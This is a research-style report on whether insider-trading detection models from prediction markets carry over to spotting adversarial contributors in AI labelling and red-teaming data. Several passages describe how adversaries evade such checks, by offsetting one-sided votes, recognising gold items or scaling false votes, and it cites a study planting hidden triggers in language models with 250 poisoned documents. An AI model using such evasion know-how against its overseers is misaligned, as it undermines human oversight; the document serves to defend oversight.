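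VPIN predicted makers' losses in single-name markets only when it was very high. Makers were profitable until VPIN reached about 0.86. Above 0.94, they lost an average of $68 per block and lost money on 59% of blocks. In broad-based markets, VPIN did not predict makers' losses. When the price of Bitcoin rises, for example, people buy contracts that pay if it ends the day high, but the price can fall again before settlement.

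The single-name result barely changed when Bartlett and O'Hara controlled for volatility, which critics had suggested was all VPIN measured. They reported no test of whether VPIN also improves on simpler warnings, such as the recent direction of trading.

The direction of trading seems to contain information. Among single-name blocks in the highest fifth, markets settled YES 35.9% of the time after heavy YES buying and 22.0% after heavy NO buying, so the odds of YES were about twice as high after YES buying. But almost two-thirds of the blocks with heavy YES buying were in markets that settled NO, so a maker who treated those buyers as informed would usually have been wrong about the outcome.

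The statistical evidence for this difference is also weaker than Bartlett and O'Hara's t-statistic of 12.44 suggests, because many blocks come from the same market and so share a single outcome. All the single-name blocks in the VPIN test come from 534 markets. In a related test that allows for shared outcomes, the result is only about twice its standard error.

### Guessing trade direction on Polymarket

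Polymarket settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which party was the taker, so researchers can check the rules for inferring trade direction from prices. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) collected 1.2 billion trade records from November 2022 to April 2026 and tested the rules on 202 million of the trades. The tick rule was right 49.83% of the time and bulk volume classification 50.51%, both close to chance.

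The tick rule fails on Polymarket because the price often stays the same through a long run of purchases or sales. If the rule's last label before such a run is wrong, it mislabels every trade in the run. Its accuracy also depends on the price. The rule was right slightly more than half the time for low-priced contracts, but only about 44% of the time for contracts at 96 to 98 cents.

Polymarket also broadcasts changes in its standing offers as they happen, and a researcher might try to infer trades from these. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) compared trade directions inferred from this feed with the blockchain record for the 100 busiest markets in a sample of 600, and found that they agreed about 59% of the time. The feed shows which side of the market changed, but not whether the buyer or the seller started the trade. Dubach cites a test on Nasdaq stocks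 in which Lee and Ready's method was right for 81% of trades.

Such errors can reverse a result. When Dubach replaced the inferred directions with the true ones, lambda changed sign in 15 of 25 markets in one week and 13 of 30 in the next. Many of the affected markets were small, and lambda is hard to estimate in those anyway. Still, a monitor that used the feed could report that buying raises the price when the true record suggests the opposite.

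Lambda is hard to interpret even when trade directions are accurate. Qin and Yang obtained mostly negative estimates over time, which would mean that prices tended to fall when takers bought. They suggest that makers' behaviour near settlement explains this, but did not test it. In another analysis with true directions, they found that about 45% of a trade's effect on the price was permanent in a typical market. Bartlett and O'Hara found almost no temporary effect on Kalshi, perhaps because they measured prices over five-minute intervals and a brief effect could disappear within that time.

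### When one-sided trading is not information

Qin and Yang also asked whether markets with a high VPIN make better forecasts. They measured each market's error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the price and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. A lower score is better, and a price that stays at 50 cents scores 0.25. Across 1,019 settled markets, higher VPIN was associated with worse forecasts. An increase in VPIN from 0.8 to 1 corresponded to a Brier score about 0.04 higher.

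This finding and the Kalshi result could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If one-sided trading comes from people who know the outcome, it should make prices more accurate, but those people also have the most to gain where the price is wrong. Suppose a contract trades at 70 cents for half its life, insiders then push it down to 30, and it settles NO. Its average Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored if the price had stayed at 50 cents, even though the insiders moved the price in the right direction. A score averaged over a market's whole life therefore doesn't show whether traders corrected an error or caused it.

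Qin and Yang's VPIN may also be weak evidence of who was trading. They could calculate it for only three of their eight categories of market, and its median was 0.97 in cryptocurrency markets and almost 1 in political ones. They attribute such high values to quiet markets, where all the trades in a block are often on the same side. Bartlett and O'Hara had the same problem until they enlarged their blocks.

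A more direct test in the same study gives little evidence that persistent one-sided trading is informed. Qin and Yang looked at runs of three or more large trades in the same direction. These trades were on the winning side 50.2% of the time, the same as trades in general. The first large trades in a market did slightly better, at 52.3%. Neither figure accounts for price, so some of the apparent skill could come from buying contracts that were already likely to pay.

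Kalshi's weather markets show most clearly how one-sided trading can mislead. Their lambda is higher than even that of the single-name markets, although nobody can know tomorrow's highest temperature in Chicago. Bartlett and O'Hara explain that weather traders all watch the same forecasts and thermometers, so they tend to buy or sell together, which moves the price a lot in a quiet market. When trading was very one-sided, the crowd was usually wrong, as markets settled YES 39.7% of the time after YES buying and 65.8% after NO buying.

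To separate such cases from informed trading, Bartlett and O'Hara estimated lambda separately for periods when takers were on the eventual winning side and periods when they were on the losing side. In single-name markets, an order on the winning side moved the price about 15 times as far as one on the losing side. The ratio was about four in weather markets, where traders are only reacting to public measurements, so a ratio above one does not prove private information.

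A market maker can't make this comparison while the market is open, because it requires the outcome. Until then, a burst of buying by informed traders can look the same as one by traders who have all read the same forecast. The maker can still use the results of earlier markets of the same type. Based on those results, it would have reason to be cautious after extreme one-sided trading in single-name markets, but to bet against the crowd in weather markets.

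## Can individual informed traders be picked out?

Lambda and VPIN describe a market's trading as a whole, so even a correct warning does not show which accounts are informed. To identify those accounts, a researcher needs to know which account made each trade. Polymarket's blockchain records a wallet address for every trade. The address links bets made from the same wallet, but it does not name the owner, and one person can own several wallets.

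### Large, well-timed bets

In the hours before the US-Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, six newly created wallets bought contracts that would pay if the US struck Iran by that day. They paid as little as 10 cents per contract and together made about $1.2 million. One wallet placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched for similar behaviour in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets between February 2024 and February 2026. They flag pairs of a wallet and a market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about others. Five signals determine a pair's score:

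- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- the size of the bet compared with the same trader's other bets
- the profit
- how soon before the event the trader bet
- how strongly the trader favoured one side

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. These bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected under Mitts and Ofir's model of chance. Mitts and Ofir estimate the unusual profit at $143 million, or about $680 per pair. They call this a lower bound because the screen covers only purchases, leaves out positions under $500 and misses insiders who deliberately bet small.

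The high win rate is weaker evidence of informed trading than it looks, because profit is one of the five signals. If everyone guessed and half of all bets won, a screen that flagged 7% of winning bets and 3% of losing ones would still have a 70% win rate among the bets it flagged. The 60 standard deviations are therefore evidence against luck only if the random benchmark was selected on profit in the same way.

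Some of the flagged traders may also be informed without being insiders. Mitts called the method "just a statistical screen" in a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. He said many cases of informed trading involve elections, and that some traders had built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential race. He counts their forecasts as nonpublic information because nobody else had them.

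### Separating skill from luck

Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues judge an account on its whole record. Their 2026 working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy*, covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes their test, called sign randomisation:

1. Add up the account's actual profit.
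2. Group its trades by event, so that bets on "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" count as one decision.
3. Flip a coin for each event. On heads, leave the trades alone. On tails, turn every purchase into a sale and every sale into a purchase, at the same price, size and time.
4. Calculate what the account would have earned.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the random version did at least as well as the real one. If it did so less than 5% of the time, the account is a "skilled winner".

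An account that made ten equal bets at 50 cents counts as skilled if nine were right, because coin flips would do at least that well only 1.1% of the time. If eight were right, the figure is 5.5%, and the account counts as a "lucky winner".

The test classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled winners and 29% as lucky winners. Nearly all the others lost money. The skilled accounts and a small number of market makers together earned more than 30% of all gains. Gomez-Cram says in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the skilled accounts' trades predict both later prices and final outcomes.

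A 5% threshold can label up to about 5% of pure guessers as skilled, so the 3.14% figure does not show that skill exists. Persistence is better evidence. When Gómez-Cram and colleagues split the events at random, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled on one part also looked skilled on the other.

Some of that persistence could come from a habit of buying favourites. Suppose a trader with no special information always pays 90 cents for contracts that have a 90% chance of paying out $1. The trader breaks even on average but has a 35% chance of winning ten such bets in a row. After that run, the random version matches the real profit only if all ten coin flips come up heads, which happens about once in a thousand tries, so the test labels the trader as skilled. The trader then has a 35% chance of earning the same label on another ten events.

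*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar test to Polymarket contracts about geopolitical events and estimates how many accounts would pass by luck. It also separates the profit from knowing whether an event will happen from the profit from knowing when. A week before the Iran strike, a contract on a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders therefore thought that if a strike came by December 31, the chance of it coming by February 28 was 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. A buyer of the February contract made 80 cents. By the paper's method, 7 cents of that came from betting that there would be a strike and 73 cents from betting on its date.

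| Accounts active on at least five questions | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tested | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Passed at the 5% level | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated share with real skill | about 0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Passed again later, if they had passed earlier | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Passed later, if they had not passed earlier | 6.4% | 9.0% |

A few accounts seem to be good at timing, although this test also flips directions, so it may reward trading habits. Adding these accounts' recent purchases to a forecast based on current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within three days.

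Past profit is also only a rough guide to future profit. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027), a conference paper with data up to October 2026, followed 1,088 Polymarket wallets that had attracted attention for their profits. A wallet that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next week as a wallet that did not. If a wallet that did not make money had an even chance, one that did would have a 72% chance. But much of the predictive power came from weeks of exactly zero profit, when wallets may have been inactive. Without those weeks, knowing a wallet's history reduced the average squared forecasting error by only about 1%.

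Jia and Sun also simulated what happens when a researcher treats linked bets as independent. Correct bets on five contracts about the same election, for example, are closer to one correct forecast than five. In the simulations, this mistake raised the share of unskilled wallets among those labeled skilled from under 1% to between 12.5% and 39.4%.

Even lasting profits need not come from information. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted offers. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts in detail and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain their performance. A study by Della Vedova, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*,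 found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had adjusted.

### Accounts that appear for one event

Sign randomisation cannot detect someone who knows a single secret. If an account makes one bet and wins, a coin flip would do as well half the time, however large the profit. The test also requires an account to have traded in at least ten events, which excludes an insider who opens a new wallet for each bet.

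Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule for possible insiders. It flags accounts that opened shortly before an event, concentrated on that event, traded and earned more than set amounts, and then became inactive. It flagged 1,950 accounts. These moved prices 7 to 12 times as far per dollar as the skilled accounts did, according to crypto.news. Other traders may have treated their orders as informed, but new accounts betting in small, thinly traded markets would also move prices a lot. Nechepurenko points out that nobody has reported how many of the flags are correct.

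The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) uses a similar profile in *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*. It gives the name "Orcas" to wallets that bet on few subjects and win more than 75% of their longshot bets, defined as bets of more than $2,500 at 35 cents or less. ACDC found 556 Orcas, of which 152 were especially successful in military and defence markets, with an average win rate of 97.2%, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*.

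The win rate is again partly a result of the definition. If 10,000 wallets each made three independent bets at a fair price of 35 cents, about 430 would win all three by luck. ACDC acknowledges that luck may explain some of its cases. Its profile includes most of the worst cases that journalists had already reported, but most of those are only suspicions.

### How a trader moves the price

A trader's effect on the price can also indicate that the trader is informed. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) starts from Kyle's model, in which an insider buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. For each trader in each market, the paper compares the price when the trader last stopped trading with the price when they return. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening might buy until the price reaches 60 cents, buy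 again after it falls to 50, and sell after it rises to 70. The paper calls a trader "price-sensitive" if a regression shows that they reliably push the price back in this way.

Bossaerts and colleagues applied the test to Almanis, a forecasting site with 2,770 users that ran from December 2015 to May 2017 and paid cash prizes. On average, 7.3% of the traders in a market were price-sensitive. They then used the outcomes to check whether these traders had improved prices. If prices are informative, a market that settles YES should usually have a higher price than one that settles NO. Price-sensitive traders' trades raised the probability of this by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while other traders' trades slightly lowered it. In the 2024 version of the study, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues also report that the price-sensitive traders earned more on average than the minimum the theory predicts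 for informed traders.

This is a better check than a win rate because the test for price-sensitive traders does not use outcomes or profits. But it only shows that the group was informed on average. A manipulator who kept pushing the price back to a false level would look just as price-sensitive. A screen based on profit would probably miss the manipulator too, since manipulators may be willing to lose money.

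The label also did not carry over well between subjects. The trader flagged most often was price-sensitive in 64 Almanis markets but not in 42 others. The label carried over better between markets where experts predicted whether scientific experiments would replicate. Those markets all drew on similar knowledge. The test also fails when prices are already good, because informed traders then have no reason to keep trading, so if it flags nobody, there may be no informed traders or a great many.

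A trader's effect on prices can persist from one period to the next in fast markets. In *Public Trader Identity*, Zhai (2026) studied Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes the wallet behind every order. Zhai ranked 2,314 wallets by how far the price moved in their favour during the ten seconds after they traded as takers. This ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with the ranking for the next ten days. Tracking the top tenth of wallets improved forecasts of the next second's price by 13% over a model with anonymous data, which was 1.6 times the largest improvement from any of 200 groups of similarly active wallets.

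Zhai does not claim that these wallets had private information. The contracts on Hyperliquid never settle on a true outcome, so the later price has to serve as a proxy for it. A wallet also needed at least 100 orders in ten days to receive a score, so the method cannot score one-off insiders.

### Measuring the leak first

Nechepurenko's information leakage score applies to a market rather than an account. It measures how much of the price's eventual move took place before the news became public:

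score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final payout − opening price)

If a contract opened at 20 cents, reached 60 just before the news and paid $1, the score is 0.5. An investigator could examine the markets with high scores and look for the accounts that bought early.

In practice, the score can rarely be calculated. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to calculate it for 12,708 Polymarket markets on subjects where insiders are plausible, and succeeded for 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed similar when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the news. Of 32 markets in documented insider cases, only one, a contract on US approval of Bitcoin funds, had a usable score. That score was 0.012, which means almost none of the price move came before the news. Fourteen of the other markets were worded too vaguely to fix a time for the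 event; for example, it was unclear what counted as a "strike".

Missing records also prevented a check on individual wallets. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) examined two markets related to the Iran conflict, but the public index of their trades covered only April 8 to 11, when the contracts were settling. The paper identified 332 wallets active in both markets but could not test whether any of them had bought before the news. The missing trades were still on the blockchain, from which Fan and colleagues later collected every Polymarket trade since November 2022.

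### Prosecuted cases as a check

To measure how often a screen is right, a researcher needs accounts whose owners are known to have had inside information. Prosecutions are the best source, but there are very few.

On April 23, 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, alleging that he used classified information about the US operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 from 13 Polymarket trades. Gómez-Cram and colleagues' insider rule had flagged three accounts in markets on that operation, and the leading account's profit matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that Israeli authorities indicted two people in February for betting with classified military information, in a case involving an account that placed seven bets. The Google employee charged in June is another case.

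| Method | What it flags | Number flagged | Evidence that the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitts and Ofir | A wallet in one market | 210,718 pairs | 69.9% win rate, but profit is part of the screen |
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues, skill test | An account across many events | 54,477 accounts | 44% pass again on other events |
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues, insider rule | An account around one event | 1,950 accounts | A match with one indictment |
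| ACDC | A wallet with successful longshot bets | 556 wallets | Includes most of the worst cases in the press |
| Bossaerts and colleagues | A trader in one market | 7.3% of traders in an average market | Their trades improve prices, judged by outcomes |

The match with the Van Dyke indictment shows that the insider rule can find a real suspect, but it is very little evidence about the other accounts on the list. A charge does not prove guilt, and prosecuted traders may be unusually easy to find. Mitts said that Van Dyke was simple to trace because he had used a personal email address, and called the case "the exception, not the norm". Investigators have also not published a list of accounts they have cleared, so nobody can measure how often a screen flags innocent traders.

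### Why most flags can be wrong

When the target group is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of a screen's flags wrong. Suppose 100 of an overseer's 10,000 contributors are adversarial, and a screen catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of the people it flags are adversarial.

A flag from this screen has a likelihood ratio of 80%/5% = 16, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds that a contributor is adversarial from 1:99 to 16:99. The next table varies the number of adversarial contributors and the false alarm rate, with the detection rate fixed at 80%.

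| Adversarial contributors out of 10,000 | Share of others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

A rule that wrongly flagged 0.1% of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts would produce about 1,700 false flags. Gómez-Cram and colleagues' list has 1,950 accounts, so most of them could be false flags even at that low error rate.

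A flag can still be a good reason to look more closely. If the overseer in the first example gives the 575 flagged contributors a second test with the same error rates, 64 adversarial contributors and about 25 others will fail both, so 72% of those who fail both will be adversarial. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. Two tests that both look for large, profitable bets would tend to flag the same lucky people.

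## What must hold for the models to carry over to oversight data?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that fits Kyle's model, Glosten and Milgrom's model, PIN or VPIN to labels or red-teaming submissions. Labeling research has its own statistical models, which Ibrahim and colleagues review. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats the oversight of AI systems that know more than their evaluators as a problem of unequal information. It presents theorems and a software prototype but doesn't estimate how many contributors are informed.

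Without direct tests, the case for using the models on oversight data depends on whether their assumptions hold there. Six assumptions matter most.

### Does an imbalance point to the truth?

An insider in a market makes money by being right, so heavy buying is evidence that a contract will pay. If contributions to oversight data lean heavily toward one answer, that can instead be evidence that the answer is wrong, because an adversarial contributor gains when the record is wrong.

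Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether answer A or answer B is correct, and 600 choose A. We would expect this result if A is correct, 20% of the voters know the answer and vote honestly, and the rest guess. We would expect the same result if B is correct and the 20% who know the answer lie while the rest guess. The vote count alone can't distinguish these cases, even with a million votes split the same way.

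When honest and lying experts both vote, only the difference between their shares affects the expected count. A crowd with 30% honest experts and 10% lying ones also produces 600 votes for the correct answer. If the two shares are equal, the vote splits evenly, however many people know the answer.

Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues proved a general version of this for prediction markets, where manipulators can cancel out informed trading so completely that the price history contains no information about the outcome. In their simulations, inference from 100 price changes became much less accurate when the weight of informed trading fell below about 15%, with the rest split equally between noise and manipulation. They also proved that the outcome can be inferred if informed traders are active and manipulators are inactive in a steady share of periods. This helps in a market because every trade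 concerns the same outcome, but each label concerns a different question, so an overseer who gets honest answers to one question still doesn't know whom to believe on the next.

Researchers who study labeling usually settle the direction by assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), for example, assumes that honest annotators do better than chance and that there are enough of them. These assumptions are easier to defend for a workforce the overseer has recruited than for a website where anyone can vote.

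Incentives also differ. Someone who pushes a market price away from the truth expects to lose money to traders who push it back, while a false vote usually earns the same fee as an honest one. Bug bounties, which pay people to report security faults, are closer to markets because they reward real findings. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* argues that bounties lead some hackers who might otherwise attack a company to report faults instead. But people file reports only to claim they found a fault, so there are no opposing reports and an imbalance can't be calculated.

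### Does the truth come out?

A researcher can calculate lambda, PIN or VPIN before a contract settles, but needs settled contracts to learn how to interpret the values. Bartlett and O'Hara had to know the outcomes to tell that one-sided trading was a warning in single-name markets and usually a mistake in weather markets.

The correct answer is never established for most labels. An overseer can mix in gold items, whose answers are already known, or carefully check a sample of ordinary items. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* suggests using such a sample to predict the value of the remaining contributions, based largely on who made each one and how that person's earlier work scored.

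Without checks, trying to find the informed workers can make the labels worse. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) analyzes algorithms that try to do this without gold items, and shows that workers may give answers they can coordinate on instead of reporting what they know. For example, if a system trusts people who agree with each other, everyone might learn to choose the longer answer, and the crowd would then look very reliable.

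Rewarding contributors for changing an evaluator's mind can also encourage them to withhold evidence. In an example by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, an evaluator gives an event a 10% chance. One fact raises this to 40%, but a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. A contributor who knows both facts earns more by withholding the second. A forecaster whose pay depended on the outcome would do better, on average, by using both.

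Red-teaming reports are easier to check than most labels because a reviewer can repeat the attack. But a failed attempt doesn't prove the report false, since a model may respond differently each time. An attack that works on 5% of tries will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes planting artificial bugs in bounty programmes. These could serve as gold items, since the organiser knows where they are.

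### Are the errors independent?

In Kyle's model, noise traders' orders are unrelated to the truth and to each other. Takers on Kalshi violate this condition by favouring YES. Annotators may violate it more seriously if they share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, or copy from the same chatbot.

Suppose ten voters, each correct 60% of the time, all choose A. If they decided independently, the probability that A is correct is about 98%. If they all copied a chatbot that is correct 60% of the time, the probability is only 60%. The vote is unanimous in both cases, so a measure such as VPIN would have the same value.

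Even weak dependence matters in a large crowd. If the votes of any two people have a correlation of 0.1 once we know the true answer, the average of 1,000 votes is about as uncertain as the average of ten independent ones.

AI tools can also produce many red-teaming reports at once. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a flood of low-quality, often AI-generated reports to bug bounty platforms. Bugcrowd, one of these platforms, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. A model like PIN, which treats unusual bursts of activity as signs of news, would probably misclassify such a flood as informed reporting.

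### Do contributors choose what to contribute?

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, customers can leave without trading, so the decision to trade is informative. The decision to label is informative too if annotators can skip questions. Suppose 20% of annotators know the answer and the rest guess. If everyone has to answer, one vote for A raises the probability that A is correct from 50% to 60%. If half of the guessers skip the question, a third of the remaining votes come from people who know, and one vote for A raises the probability to 67%.

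An overseer who assigns every item gives up this signal. The overseer also decides how many votes each item receives, so PIN loses the unusual counts it relies on. Votes also have no equivalent of order size, because a confident trader can buy more contracts but a confident annotator still has only one vote. Asking annotators how confident they are would replace some of that information, but anyone can claim to be certain, so a later check would have to penalize false confidence.

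Assigning work to contributors also helps, because adversaries then can't choose when to act the way activist investors choose when to trade. Red-teamers and forecasters usually can choose, so their timing can contain information.

### What changes when the overseer knows who contributed?

A dealer's customers are anonymous, but an overseer usually knows which account submitted each item and can keep a record of the account's results. The record also helps the overseer tell whether an account's votes point toward or away from the correct answer. An account that gets nearly every gold item wrong is probably adversarial, and the overseer can reverse its votes if it behaves the same way on other items.

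Zhai's study of wallets on Hyperliquid gives an idea of how much tracking identity adds. After adjusting for market conditions and order size, the study found that past performance made almost no difference among the lowest-ranked three-quarters of wallets. For the top 5%, the price moved an average of 0.03% in the wallet's favour within ten seconds of a trade. Tracking the highest-ranked wallets improved forecasts by 13%, but raised the share of price variation the forecasts explained by only 1.4 percentage points.

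Some of the improvement at the moment of a trade came from predicting the direction of the next order. When Zhai gave both forecasting models that direction, 61% of the improvement remained. Identity therefore added a modest amount of information that the orders alone did not contain, mainly by picking out a small group.

An overseer loses most of this advantage if accounts are easy to create. If 5% of tasks are gold items, an account that completes 40 tasks gets only two on average, and about one such account in eight gets none. An adversary could replace each account before the overseer could learn anything from its record.

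Bug bounty platforms have responded by limiting what new accounts can do. Oyama and colleagues report that Immunefi lets a new researcher file one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. The Node.js programme on HackerOne stopped accepting reports from researchers without a track record, which also excludes honest newcomers.

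### Who loses when the receiver is wrong?

A market maker posts prices and loses money if they are wrong. The learning part of the model doesn't depend on these losses, since an overseer can treat the current belief in answer A as a price and revise it after every vote. But the losses help the market maker notice mistakes in its assumptions. In the earlier example of a $1 contract, a market maker who assumes that 10% of customers are informed when the true figure is 20% sets a 10-cent spread and loses an average of 5 cents on the first trade. An overseer who makes the same mistake pays annotators the same fee regardless, and may not notice the mistake until the trained model behaves badly.

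A company that runs a bug bounty posts a reward, pays people to read the reports, and suffers the damage if attackers find a fault that nobody reported. Oyama and colleagues modelled what happens when a platform makes reporting harder, for example by requiring a working demonstration of each fault. In their main example, the number of expert researchers fell from about 26 to 9. If reading reports cost the company nothing, its profit fell from 36.9 to 35.7 units. With a moderate reading cost, profit barely changed, and when the reading cost was above a threshold, profit rose. These results assume that the company doesn't adjust its reward.

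The entry cost in Oyama and colleagues' model drives away experts, whereas a wide spread discourages uninformed customers, because informed ones have more to gain from trading. The attackers in the model never use the platform, so they don't incur this cost. But someone who wants to mislead an AI developer with false reports has to submit them, so an entry cost would apply to that kind of adversary.

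### What more noise does to an adversary

In Kyle's one-round model, an insider trades more when there is more noise, so the extra noise doesn't hide more of the insider's information. The same reasoning applies to an adversary who can cast more votes as the crowd grows, but not to one with a fixed number of votes.

If an overseer accepts the majority answer and everyone except the adversary is guessing, the adversary's answer would be accepted half of the time by chance alone.

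| Number of guessers | Typical gap between the answers by chance | Adversary's success rate with 10 votes | Votes needed for an 84% success rate | Those votes as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 84% | 10 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 54% | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50.4% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

An adversary limited to 10 votes fails when there is extra noise, but one who can cast more votes as the noise grows succeeds as often as before. That adversary also makes up a shrinking share of the crowd, so the false votes are harder to find by checking a sample.

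Informative votes are a much better defence. If each honest voter is correct 60% of the time, 100 voters favour the correct answer by about 20 votes and 10,000 favour it by about 2,000. The number of votes the adversary needs then grows in proportion to the crowd, not to its square root.

Extra honest data may not stop even a fixed-budget adversary who can do harm without winning a majority. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

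The risk of being caught can limit how far an adversary scales up. Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Wealth or Stealth?*, added prosecution to Kyle's model. The combined net order of N ordinary traders is typically proportional to the square root of N, and without legal risk the insider trades on that scale. If the insider could be prosecuted, the best order is proportional to a smaller power of N, and that power depends on how much a larger crowd interferes with investigations. If a larger crowd doesn't interfere at all, the insider trades on the scale of a single ordinary trader.

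Ma and colleagues fitted the model to data on 320 people whom the SEC charged with insider trading in the 1980s. In a typical estimate, the insider traded about 17 times as much as an ordinary trader, but only a thirteenth the size of the crowd's typical net order. The data leave out everyone the SEC didn't catch. Still, the model suggests that an overseer who can investigate individual accounts as well in a large crowd as in a small one gains more than one who only measures the total imbalance.

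### When contributors know the measure

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested how illegal insiders adapt to legal risk, using 530 SEC investigations and two events that changed insiders' expected penalties. Insiders who faced more risk traded less aggressively, traded earlier and concentrated on more valuable tips. The higher risk restrained them, but a detector designed to find large trades just before an announcement would probably have missed more of the trades they still made.

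Informed trading can also shift later. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) models a regulator who can catch the insider at any moment until the asset's value becomes public. The insider may trade more intensely as that date approaches, because the regulator has less time left to act. Heavier penalties do not make up for weaker scrutiny. By analogy, annotators whose contracts are about to end might pose the greatest risk to an overseer.

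A measure of one-sidedness is especially easy to evade. An adversary who wants to cast five votes for the left-hand answer can offset them with five votes for the right-hand answer on questions they don't care about, so the imbalance over all ten votes is zero.

Gold items lose much of their value if workers can recognise them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, showed that colluding workers can recognise gold items because the set of them is small. In the paper's experiment, workers who were warned about gold items spent more time on them but did not neglect the other items, so the overall quality of their work rose. An adversary would have no reason to take that care with the other items.

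Random checks are harder to evade because knowing the rule doesn't reveal which votes the overseer will check. If an overseer checks 2% of votes at random, there is an 87% chance that it checks at least one of a contributor's 100 false votes. The overseer still needs a way to find the right answer for the votes it checks.

Forecasting markets come closest to meeting the models' conditions, and labels are the furthest from them.

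| Condition | Labels | Red-teaming submissions | Forecasting markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed people gain by being right, so their direction points to the truth | Only if the overseer checks answers and rewards accuracy | Partly, where bounties pay for real faults | Mostly, except for manipulators willing to lose money |
| The truth comes out | Rarely, except on gold items and checked samples | Often, if reviewers can repeat the attack | Yes, at settlement |
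| Errors are independent | Doubtful, because of shared biases and copied AI answers | Doubtful, because many people use the same tools | Doubtful, because traders share forecasts and favour YES |
| Contributors choose when and how much to contribute | No, if the overseer assigns items | Yes | Yes |
| Contributors are anonymous | Usually not, unless accounts are cheap | Usually not, unless accounts are cheap | To other traders, though some markets publish wallet addresses |
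| The receiver posts a price and loses money when it is wrong | No, the fee is fixed and the harm appears later | Partly, through rewards, review costs and missed faults | Yes for market makers, no for someone who only reads the forecast |

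## Can the models find informed or adversarial labellers?

An overseer usually knows which account gave each label, and statisticians were using that kind of information before Glosten and Milgrom published their model. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each person's error rates and the true answers together, without knowing either in advance.

### Estimating each labeller's error rates

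The Dawid-Skene model describes each labeller with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each possible label for each true label. Here is an invented example for a cautious labeller who marks an AI system's answers as harmful or harmless.

| The answer is really | Labeller marks it harmful | Labeller marks it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless | 30% | 70% |

When this labeller marks an answer as harmless, the likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" is 70/5 = 14. When they mark one as harmful, the ratio in favour of "harmful" is only 95/30, or about 3.

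An overseer who knew every labeller's matrix could combine the labels with Bayes' rule. Since it doesn't, it estimates the matrices and the answers together, usually with a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the true answer.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with these guesses to estimate their confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each answer is for every item.
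4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Accurate labellers can have far more influence than others. One who is right 90% of the time adds 2.20 to the log-odds of an answer, slightly more than five labellers combined who are each right 60% of the time.

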